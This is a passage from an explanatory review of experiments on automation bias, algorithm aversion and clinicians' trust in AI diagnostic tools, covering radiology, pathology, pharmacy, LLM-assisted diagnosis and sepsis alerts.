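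Every reader worked without AI first and with it six weeks later, so anything else that made them less inclined to recall women in the second round would look like an effect of the AI. Randomising the order would have dealt with this.

On cancers that the AI missed, eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations per second when readers used AI and 0.47 when they didn't. On false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. In a news report on the study, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But the fixation rate fell by about 6% while sensitivity fell by nearly half, so it seems likely that readers looked at many of these cancers and decided not to recall the patient. Hall sensibly advises radiologists to search just as thoroughly when the AI marks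 nothing, but this won't help a reader who sees the cancer and dismisses it because the AI hasn't marked it.

AI does not always make radiologists look less carefully. In a study reported in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and looked longer at regions that contained lesions. Taib and colleagues found that gaze changed only where the AI was wrong.

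They suggest that manufacturers set their thresholds to avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on cases with no marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Another reason for caution is that 26 of the 40 mammograms with marks in this test set did show cancer, whereas in ordinary screening almost all marks are false and dismissing them can become a habit.

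### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

A mark on an image at least shows a radiologist where to look, but a chatbot gives a diagnosis and an argument for it. Sánchez suggests that checking such advice takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis from scratch. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors handle mistakes in this advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

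In *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences, each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference material. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. They wrote in a registry entry for the trial that the errors would be subtle but clinically significant, and that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

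Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps, according to *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), an earlier registration of the trial. Participants with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

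These averages include the cases on which both groups saw the same unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the three flawed cases, where the gap was about 23 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also voluntary, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The loss among doctors who read the flawed advice may therefore have been larger still. But some of the gap may reflect under-reliance, if doctors who spotted one planted error stopped trusting the good advice on other cases.

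GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer close to the best models available. The model's age matters less here than in most studies of language models, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

The trial can't show whether AI training works, because all 44 doctors had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost more points, fewer or the same number. The course was also general, closer to a lesson in AI literacy than to failure-specific training. Even knowing where GPT-4o usually fails would have been of limited use, because somebody else had inserted the errors.

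The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Two other trials did have such a group, but the benefit they found from AI differed widely. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same Pakistani group, trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors and found median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

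Doctors who lose 14 points to planted errors are still well ahead of doctors with no AI if access to a model adds about 27 points, but well behind them if it adds 2. Comparing scores directly across the trials doesn't show which is the case. The doctors with flawed advice scored far above the earlier trial's group without AI (73.3% against 42.6%), but those with unaltered advice also scored 13.5 points more than their counterparts in the earlier trial, so the cases were probably easier or the marking more generous.

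### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter or the wrong patient's blood results will also reason less well, and nobody would call that automation bias. The term implies that people favour advice because it comes from a machine. The trial compared flawed and good advice, both from ChatGPT, so it could not show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

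A control group could isolate the effect of the advice coming from an AI. These doctors would receive the same flawed text, presented as the opinion of an experienced colleague. If they did just as badly, the problem would be how doctors handle advice in general. If they did better, the difference would measure how much harder it is to resist a mistake from an AI than from a colleague.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run this comparison with chest X-rays. Their participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Participants reviewed eight cases, each with a short patient history and a recommended diagnosis, and the diagnosis was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from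 an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Their lower rating of AI advice may not be a stable finding. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment that used only correct advice, doctors rated AI advice more highly than human advice.

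These results partly support the objection. Each participant saw only two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. People wrote all the advice, so its content did not vary with the label. Real AI systems can make mistakes that no colleague would make, and a chatbot can defend a mistake in confident prose. Gaube and colleagues also point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may present its advice before they have looked.

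Whether the effect is specific to machines matters a good deal for designing a training course, though it may matter little to a hospital, since a wrong recommendation harms the patient either way. If doctors accept bad advice from any source, practice in testing a recommendation against the evidence would be more useful than lectures on the dangers of AI. Gaube and colleagues have some evidence for this. Wrong advice was more convincing on cases where recognising the error took extra work, such as adjusting the contrast, or required knowing that abnormalities behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs are easy to miss. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only eight cases and the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards.

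### Experience helps, but not enough

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Gaube and colleagues found that about 28% of radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues in which the least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Every one of these groups was sometimes misled, and the British screening readers who lost 32 points of sensitivity had a median of 14 years in the job.

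Radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them, show a similar pattern. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant got three examinations from a set of 21 and answered unaided, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used the AI's real errors instead of planting any. The AI had done well on its laboratory test set, but it was wrong on 9 of these 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital.

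| | AI right: accuracy before and after | AI wrong: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

The qualified radiographers gained slightly more than the students when the AI was right and lost less than half as much when it was wrong. They seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong, not just less trusting. Students were also more likely to say that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%). This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not.

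There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. The unaided answers were about single images, while the final answers were about whole examinations. A fracture may be visible in only one of the views, so some of the change may have nothing to do with the AI. More than two in five participants also did the task on a mobile phone.

The evidence from pathology is thinner but more revealing, because it follows individual diagnoses. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides from biopsies of the larynx twice, with and without an AI's diagnosis, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The wrong advice again came from the AI's own errors. With AI, the pathologists detected 88.8% of invasive cancers, up from 82.7%. Over 312 readings of cancer slides, that is about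 35 missed diagnoses instead of 54.

The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses. In five of the 19, the pathologist had recognised the cancer on the same slide when working without AI, so lack of skill is not a convincing explanation. However, pathologists sometimes change their minds about a slide for no particular reason, and the study did not include a second unaided reading to measure how often this happens.

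The worst of these mistakes came from a recently certified pathologist and one who did not specialise in this part of the body. Both followed the AI when it called an invasive cancer a mild abnormality or normal tissue. One specialist rejected a similar suggestion and diagnosed a severe precancerous change, which was still wrong but less dangerous. Another specialist accepted the AI's diagnosis of severe precancerous change. Four people and five readings are far too few to estimate how much experience helps.

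All 19 shared misses came from six slides that the AI got wrong. These slides had recognisable features, including tissue cut at an awkward angle, crushed tissue and cancer hidden beneath a normal surface, and the AI displayed a low confidence score on all six. The pathologists had received a written guide and a video tutorial on using the tool, yet the less experienced ones did not act on the scores. Clinicians could learn to spot this kind of failure, but the experiment suggests that a general briefing does not teach them to.

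Confidence scores will not always give that warning. For one fracture in the radiography study, the AI was 99.3% confident in the wrong answer.

The pathologists also handled false alarms much better than missed cancers. The AI mistook severe precancerous change for invasive cancer on three slides, twice with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected it on all three. As in the British screening study, the AI's missed cancers misled experienced readers more than its false alarms did. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who readily followed suggestions that were too high, may have lacked the skill to dismiss a false alarm even when they knew where to look.

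It isn't clear whether experience makes clinicians less deferential or just better at reading images. Among the radiologists Gaube and colleagues tested, those with more years of experience were more accurate, but neither experience nor any other characteristic measured significantly predicted who would be misled by wrong advice. That fits the view that experience helps mainly by giving doctors a better opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. It also means that a department can't identify the clinicians most at risk by seniority alone.

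### From test sets to patients

In all these experiments the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors | Did the clinicians also work without advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | Planted | No |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) | Real tool, selected cases | Yes, six weeks earlier |
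| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%) | Planted | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | Planted | No |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 (43%) | Real model | Yes, just before |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | About 41 of 115 (36%) | Real model | Yes, at least two weeks apart |

(The pathology figure is an estimate from the model's accuracy on each type of tissue, and many of those errors confused neighbouring grades.)

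Average accuracy in an experiment like this therefore depends partly on how many wrong suggestions the researchers choose to include. If the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, regardless of how many were wrong, they would be right on about 62% of mammograms when 30% of the suggestions are wrong, and on about 77% when 5% are wrong.

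The same goes for the missed cancers. Suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer and the AI misses two of them. A 32-point drop in radiologists' sensitivity on those two would mean 0.64 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women. To make up for it, radiologists would need to raise their sensitivity by 8 percentage points on the eight cancers that the AI marks. They may well manage that, but a test set in which the AI misses 14 of 40 cancers is a poor guide to whether the gains would offset the losses.

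Clinicians are also likely to be less alert when errors are rare, as the earlier research on automation and rare cancers suggests, so the experiments could be too optimistic in this respect. Two-thirds of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Hall quotes an editorial on the Taib study by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who worries that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

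Experimenters who plant errors by hand also decide whether those errors follow a pattern. If they scatter the errors, they can show that people accept wrong advice, but they can't test whether people could use knowledge of a failure mode. The studies that used an AI's own mistakes are better in this respect.

No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, and the participants knew it. Responsibility for a real patient might make a doctor more careful, but a real shift also brings interruptions, a queue of patients and pressure to finish, which are absent when she works through six written cases in 75 minutes. Researchers have begun to test remedies under the same artificial conditions, including a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

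Experiments built around wrong advice can also make ignoring the AI look like good judgement. A doctor in the Qazi trial who never opened ChatGPT could not be misled by the planted errors, and the comparison between the two groups would not show what she had lost by ignoring the good advice. The pathology study gives some idea of the possible loss. On the cancer slides, the AI's mistakes may have led the pathologists to get five diagnoses wrong that they had made correctly on their own. In another 15 readings, the AI correctly identified an invasive cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist called it precancerous.

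## Experiments on rejecting correct advice and on losing trust after an error

Statistical formulas often forecast better than people do, yet people choosing between the two often pick the human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm's mistakes is part of the reason. Participants decided whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a human, and some of them first watched the algorithm make forecasts. Those who had watched it were less confident in it and chose it less often, although it forecast better than the human. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform the human.

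Dietvorst and colleagues report that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Someone who cared only about accuracy would lose confidence in both equally. This reaction can lead people to reject correct advice, as it did for the radiologist in the 1,000-scan example, who gave up 100 correct readings when she abandoned her software.

These participants had to commit to one forecaster before they saw its predictions. A hospital faces that kind of choice when it decides whether to buy a tool. A radiologist, by contrast, usually sees the scan and the advice together, and can accept one mark and dismiss the next. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three forecasting studies with money at stake and found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.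 Clinicians can nearly always override their software, so they may be less averse to it than the participants who had to commit in advance.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Later research is mixed. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, cite some studies in which people avoid algorithmic advice, some in which they prefer it and some that found no difference. They consider the medical evidence more consistent, and describe an experiment in which people preferred a human radiologist to read an MRI scan even though they knew the algorithm was more accurate. But a preference need not affect decisions. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as much.

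Van Maanen and colleagues looked for aversion in how long people took to decide. In each of two experiments, 46 laypeople saw X-rays of arms, hands, legs and feet. Each image came with a verdict, "fractured" or "not fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. They believed that the verdicts came from an AI for half of the session, and from other participants (in the first experiment) or trained radiologists (in the second) for the other half.

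Participants spent 90 milliseconds longer on AI advice than on advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than on advice from radiologists. In the first experiment, they agreed with the AI as often as with people. In the second, they agreed with it slightly less often when it correctly reported that nothing was broken (88% versus 92%).

The researchers interpreted the delay using an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing builds up over time, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. A person may be slow because the evidence builds up slowly, which could mean that she finds AI advice less informative, or because she has set a higher threshold and so wants more evidence before deciding. The estimates suggested a higher threshold for AI advice, although support for this was weaker in the second experiment, where one of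 the four comparisons showed the opposite.

This looks more like caution than rejection, and the effect is tiny. Participants' general tendency to agree with advice from any source was 5 to 30 times as large as this effect. In the first experiment, a coding error made the AI slightly less accurate than the human advisers (64% versus 67%), which gave participants a small reason to hesitate.

### What a single failure does

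Research on industrial automation had found a loss of trust after errors much earlier. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, cites a 1992 report by Lee and Moray that a single failure can considerably reduce an operator's trust. Reichenbach and colleagues studied what happens after such a failure. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

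For one group, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault and got the next 20 right. Another group saw 20 correct diagnoses without the early error. Trust fell sharply in the group that saw the error, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and rose slowly over the next ten without reaching the other group's level. Some of this gap was justified, since an aid that has made one error deserves slightly less trust than one that has made none. Both groups saw a wrong diagnosis at the end, and trust fell less in the group that had already seen one.

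The early failure also made the students more careful. Those who had seen it looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. A fall in trust can therefore improve reliance. Reichenbach and colleagues did not measure how often the students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the failure also caused under-reliance.

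### How pharmacists' trust moves from case to case

In the closest clinical equivalent, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (2026), Kim, Rowell and colleagues had 50 licensed US pharmacists check simulated prescriptions. With help from an image-recognition model, the pharmacists decided whether a photograph of the filled bottle matched a photograph of the prescribed pills. The model is normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose cases on which it was right only 79% of the time. After each case, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

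Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after a wrong recommendation and 3.0 points after a right one. Kim and colleagues call this imbalance a negativity bias. Both changes in trust became smaller as the pharmacists gained experience with the tool.

Such a strong reaction to errors has several possible explanations. People may expect a machine to be perfect, so that one mistake violates an expectation they would never have of a colleague. They may notice errors more than successes, or they may treat one error as typical of the tool's performance.

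Trust can fall more after an error than it rises after a success without anyone being biased, because someone who expects a tool to be right learns more from an error than from a success. By Laplace's rule, after ten successes in a row, an eleventh raises the estimated chance of another success by less than a percentage point, while an error lowers it by about seven. In general, if the current estimate of a tool's accuracy is p, an error should move it p ÷ (1 − p) times as far as a success does. At 79% accuracy, that is 3.8 times. The pharmacists' trust moved 5.3 times as far, so by this standard they gave errors somewhat too much weight.

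The size of the changes is harder to justify. After 50 cases, one more error should lower an estimate of the tool's accuracy by about 1.5 points. A drop of 16 points is roughly what we would see if someone judged the tool by its last five recommendations, which fits the idea that people treat one error as typical. These rates also suggest that trust can recover, because about five correct recommendations make up for one error, and a tool that is 98.5% accurate gives about 65 for every error. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. Kim and colleagues also point out that errors may be more striking when they are rare.

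The idea that people expect perfection has mixed support. The engineering students' trust fell sharply even though they knew their aid was imperfect. But the idea would explain why Dietvorst's participants forgave a human more readily than an algorithm for the same mistake. The other two explanations do not obviously account for this difference.

Kim and colleagues also report that trust fell furthest when the AI challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted the pills. This is plausible, but their results table lists far fewer rejections of correctly filled bottles than the design would have produced, so the finding needs checking.

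In 93% of its errors, the AI mistook one pill for another of the same colour and shape. A pharmacist who knew this could have kept trusting the AI on distinctive-looking pills and checked the imprint on the others. The paper describes a video that explained the task and the AI's features, but it doesn't mention any teaching about this pattern.

Because the pharmacists saw about 21 errors in every 100 cases, the study can't show how trust recovers after a single vivid error. The evidence that a single failure lowers trust for a long time comes from other groups, such as the engineering students.

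### When trust falls but pharmacists keep using the advice

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial that recorded 30 pharmacists' decisions as well as their trust. Each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions with AI and 100 without. Half of the pharmacists saw four checkboxes that showed whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of how certain the AI was. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

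| AI's recommendation | Without AI | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accept the pills (60 cases) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly reject them (22 cases) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly reject them (16 cases) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly accept them (2 cases) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

(The figures without AI are averages for correctly and incorrectly filled bottles, and come from different prescriptions.)

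Pharmacists with checkboxes alone went against about 3% of correct recommendations and followed about 19% of wrong ones. With the histogram, the rates were about 5% and 14%. These rates include decisions the pharmacists would have made anyway, so they do not strictly measure under-reliance and over-reliance. Even so, there is no sign in them that the pharmacists had stopped relying on the AI.

Yet Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* that the same pharmacists' trust fell more after an error than it rose after a correct recommendation. Lower trust may have done so little damage because a pharmacist who doubted the AI had only to compare two photographs. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking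 analysis of the trial, found that pharmacists looked at the filled bottle as often with AI as without it. They spent longer on the photographs when the AI's advice was wrong.

Pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted the AI more by the end, but they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall than those with checkboxes alone (93.1% against 94.2%). Their trust tended to fall after the AI had correctly rejected the wrong drug, probably because 16 of the 22 histograms in those cases showed that the AI was uncertain.

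Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong drug, the most dangerous kind of error. But there were only two such cases and 15 pharmacists in each group, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions out of 30 versus 23.

### Doctors with low and high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) examined the link between trust and decisions in *Adjust for Trust*. Citing a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, they assume that people who trust a system more are more likely to accept its advice, other things being equal. They recruited doctors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients from their age, sex and symptoms. For each patient, doctors first chose from four conditions on their own, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again.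 They then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The researchers simulated the AI. For each patient, they drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% at random and made the AI's answer correct with that probability. The AI was right 71% of the time overall, and the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own.

When doctors' latest trust rating was low, they rejected 68% of the correct advice that contradicted them, compared with 40% otherwise. When it was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong advice, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with higher trust accepted more of both correct and wrong advice, which suggests that trust mainly affected how much advice they took overall.

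These figures don't prove that low trust caused the rejections. A self-confident doctor may both rate the AI low and keep her own answers, and the analysis pools decisions from all the doctors. There were only 20 doctors, and by a rough calculation they disagreed with the AI about 260 times in total. Across this experiment and two with laypeople, Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer. They calculated these from the average at each trust level, which removes the variation between individuals and makes the link look stronger than it is for any one doctor.

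Distrust was also sometimes justified, since the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI on average. The AI's errors fell at random, so a doctor who is right 74% of the time should switch only when the AI's stated confidence is above 74%, as it was for a little under half of its recommendations. She would have needed to check the confidence figure for each patient, because the AI's overall accuracy would not have shown her which recommendations those were. Training on the AI's specific failure modes would not have helped, because the simulated AI had none.

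### Changing the advice when trust is too low or too high

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether the AI could correct for a person's level of trust. When the latest rating was below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences, written in advance by the language model GPT-4o. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. The researchers tested these explanations on doctors and on laypeople answering school science questions, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each group.

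When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Neither interfered with the other when the researchers combined them. Supporting explanations produced the largest gains among laypeople using an overconfident AI, but the researchers could not recruit enough doctors to test that condition on them.

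Doctors who saw a supporting explanation for every patient made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to many misleading ones, because the AI generates supporting explanations for its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

The explanations may not account for all of the gains, because participants who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could give a final answer. The researchers also compared low-trust decisions between the groups with and without explanations. But an explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI later, so the two sets of decisions may come from different kinds of people. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem, and the gains from counter-explanations were smaller in that comparison.

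The researchers also tested delays without explanations, but only on laypeople. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the advice appeared reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, they displayed a message for ten seconds before the advice saying that the AI was "thinking", although it was doing no extra work. This did little to reduce under-reliance. A possible explanation is that people who trust the AI too much mainly need time to question its advice, but a delay doesn't give people who distrust it the reason they need to believe it.

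Most of these experiments used simulated advice, but the researchers found a similar benefit when they repeated the science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

A hospital would find the method hard to copy, because its software would need to estimate how much each doctor trusted the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers, and none detected low or high trust well. Their participants also learned the right answer after every case, whereas a doctor may learn it much later or never.

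### Refusing right advice with no error in sight

Doctors also reject correct advice in experiments that give them no obvious way to discover the AI's mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They did this with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

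According to the paper, the doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. That is a share of all 1,034 decisions analysed, including hundreds in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. In 240 of the 1,034 decisions, the doctor was wrong without AI and the AI was right. The doctor stayed wrong in 154 of those 240, or 64%, close to the rough two-thirds implied by Cabitza and colleagues' simulations.

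Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, ran a larger experiment with 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants diagnosed middle-ear disease from 21 photographs of eardrums, then saw the same photographs again with invented AI advice, which was right for 18 of them.

| | Stayed wrong despite right advice | Went from right to wrong after wrong advice |
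|---|---|---|
| Roser and colleagues | 154 of 240 (64%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Hedman and colleagues | 746 of 1,530 (49%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |

The endoscopists' two rates add up to 93%, so they distinguished little between correct and wrong advice. In the Swedish experiment the rates add up to 103%, so whether participants changed their answers had almost nothing to do with whether the advice was right. The choice of photographs explains part of this. On the three photographs with wrong advice, 41% of unaided answers were correct, compared with 67% on the others, so participants were more likely to be unsure when the advice was wrong.

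Some changes had nothing to do with the advice. In 284 of the 3,132 cases (9%) where a Swedish participant had given the right diagnosis and the AI agreed, the participant still changed to a wrong one. Like the pathology study, this one did not include a second reading without AI, so it could not measure how common such changes are.

The endoscopists would have made more correct decisions if they had followed the AI every time, but the benefit is smaller than Roser and colleagues suggest. They write that around 16% more cases would have been right. By their table, the number of correct decisions would have risen from 770 to 880, a gain of 11 percentage points. The doctors would have gained 165 correct decisions by accepting the right recommendations they disregarded, but lost the 55 they made when the AI was wrong.

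Roser and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion explains the rejections, especially among experts. The evidence for this is thin. The four experts stayed wrong in 41 of the 57 cases (72%) in which the AI could have corrected them, and the other 18 doctors in 113 of 183 (62%). The paper reports a statistically significant difference only for 11 decisions, in which doctors changed a correct answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with them. Distrust of the AI could hardly explain these changes.

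The doctors' stated attitudes don't suggest much aversion either. The 16 who answered a survey rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 on benign cases and 3.4 on cancerous or precancerous ones. Self-anchoring would produce the same pattern of refusals as aversion, and the study had no group that received the same advice from a colleague, which would be needed to distinguish them.

The AI's highlighting had stayed on the screen without a break for more than three seconds in 82% of the changes from wrong to right, but in only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. An unsteady highlight could therefore be a sign of a likely error that doctors might learn to recognise, though the study did not test this. When asked afterwards why they had ignored the AI, the endoscopists often had no specific reason and said only that its advice "did not feel right".

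## What happened to tools in everyday clinical use

In an experiment, researchers know whether a clinician was right to reject a tool's advice. In an ordinary hospital, the software may record only that she rejected it. Judging her decision requires measuring how accurate the tool is on that hospital's patients. Finding out whether the tool helps those patients also requires comparing them with similar patients treated without it. Few studies of tools in everyday use do both.

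### Sepsis alerts that were usually wrong

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and treatment has to start quickly. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that warns hospital staff when a patient may have it. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Wong and colleagues did so in 2021, using data from 38,455 hospitalisations in one health system. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

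These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these 66 and gave about 159 false alarms. An alert therefore raised the chance of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to about 5%.

A doctor who disagreed with every alert would have been right almost nine times in ten, so a very high override rate would not have been a sign of under-reliance. That doesn't settle whether she should have checked the patients first. She would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, which takes 40 minutes at five minutes each. That could be worthwhile for such a dangerous disease, unless she already suspected sepsis in the patients who had it.

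Most of the sepsis tool's alerts were wrong, and the absence of an alert did not reliably rule out sepsis. A doctor could not easily have discovered this on her own, because she sees alerts one patient at a time. Knowing the tool's overall performance would have helped.

Clinicians can't learn about some failures from their own cases, so somebody has to measure those failures and tell them. Sánchez describes a 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

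Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to neglect correct ones, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the software's warnings and escalates the cases that need action, so doctors no longer have to check every alert. Patients received antibiotics sooner, but a nurse dedicated to finding sepsis might have achieved some of that improvement without an algorithm.

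A programme in five emergency departments raises the same difficulty. It combined automated monitoring with specialised nurses and remote consultations, and compliance with the US standard for early sepsis care rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Nguyen and colleagues add that researchers still dispute whether such compliance improves survival. Reviewers may also disagree about which alerts came in time, because they often disagree about when sepsis began. In a three-hospital study cited by Nguyen and colleagues, reviewers agreed in only 36% of cases on when it had begun.

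### Advice on request in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its record system. The tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback. The most detailed kind ran to several paragraphs, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*.

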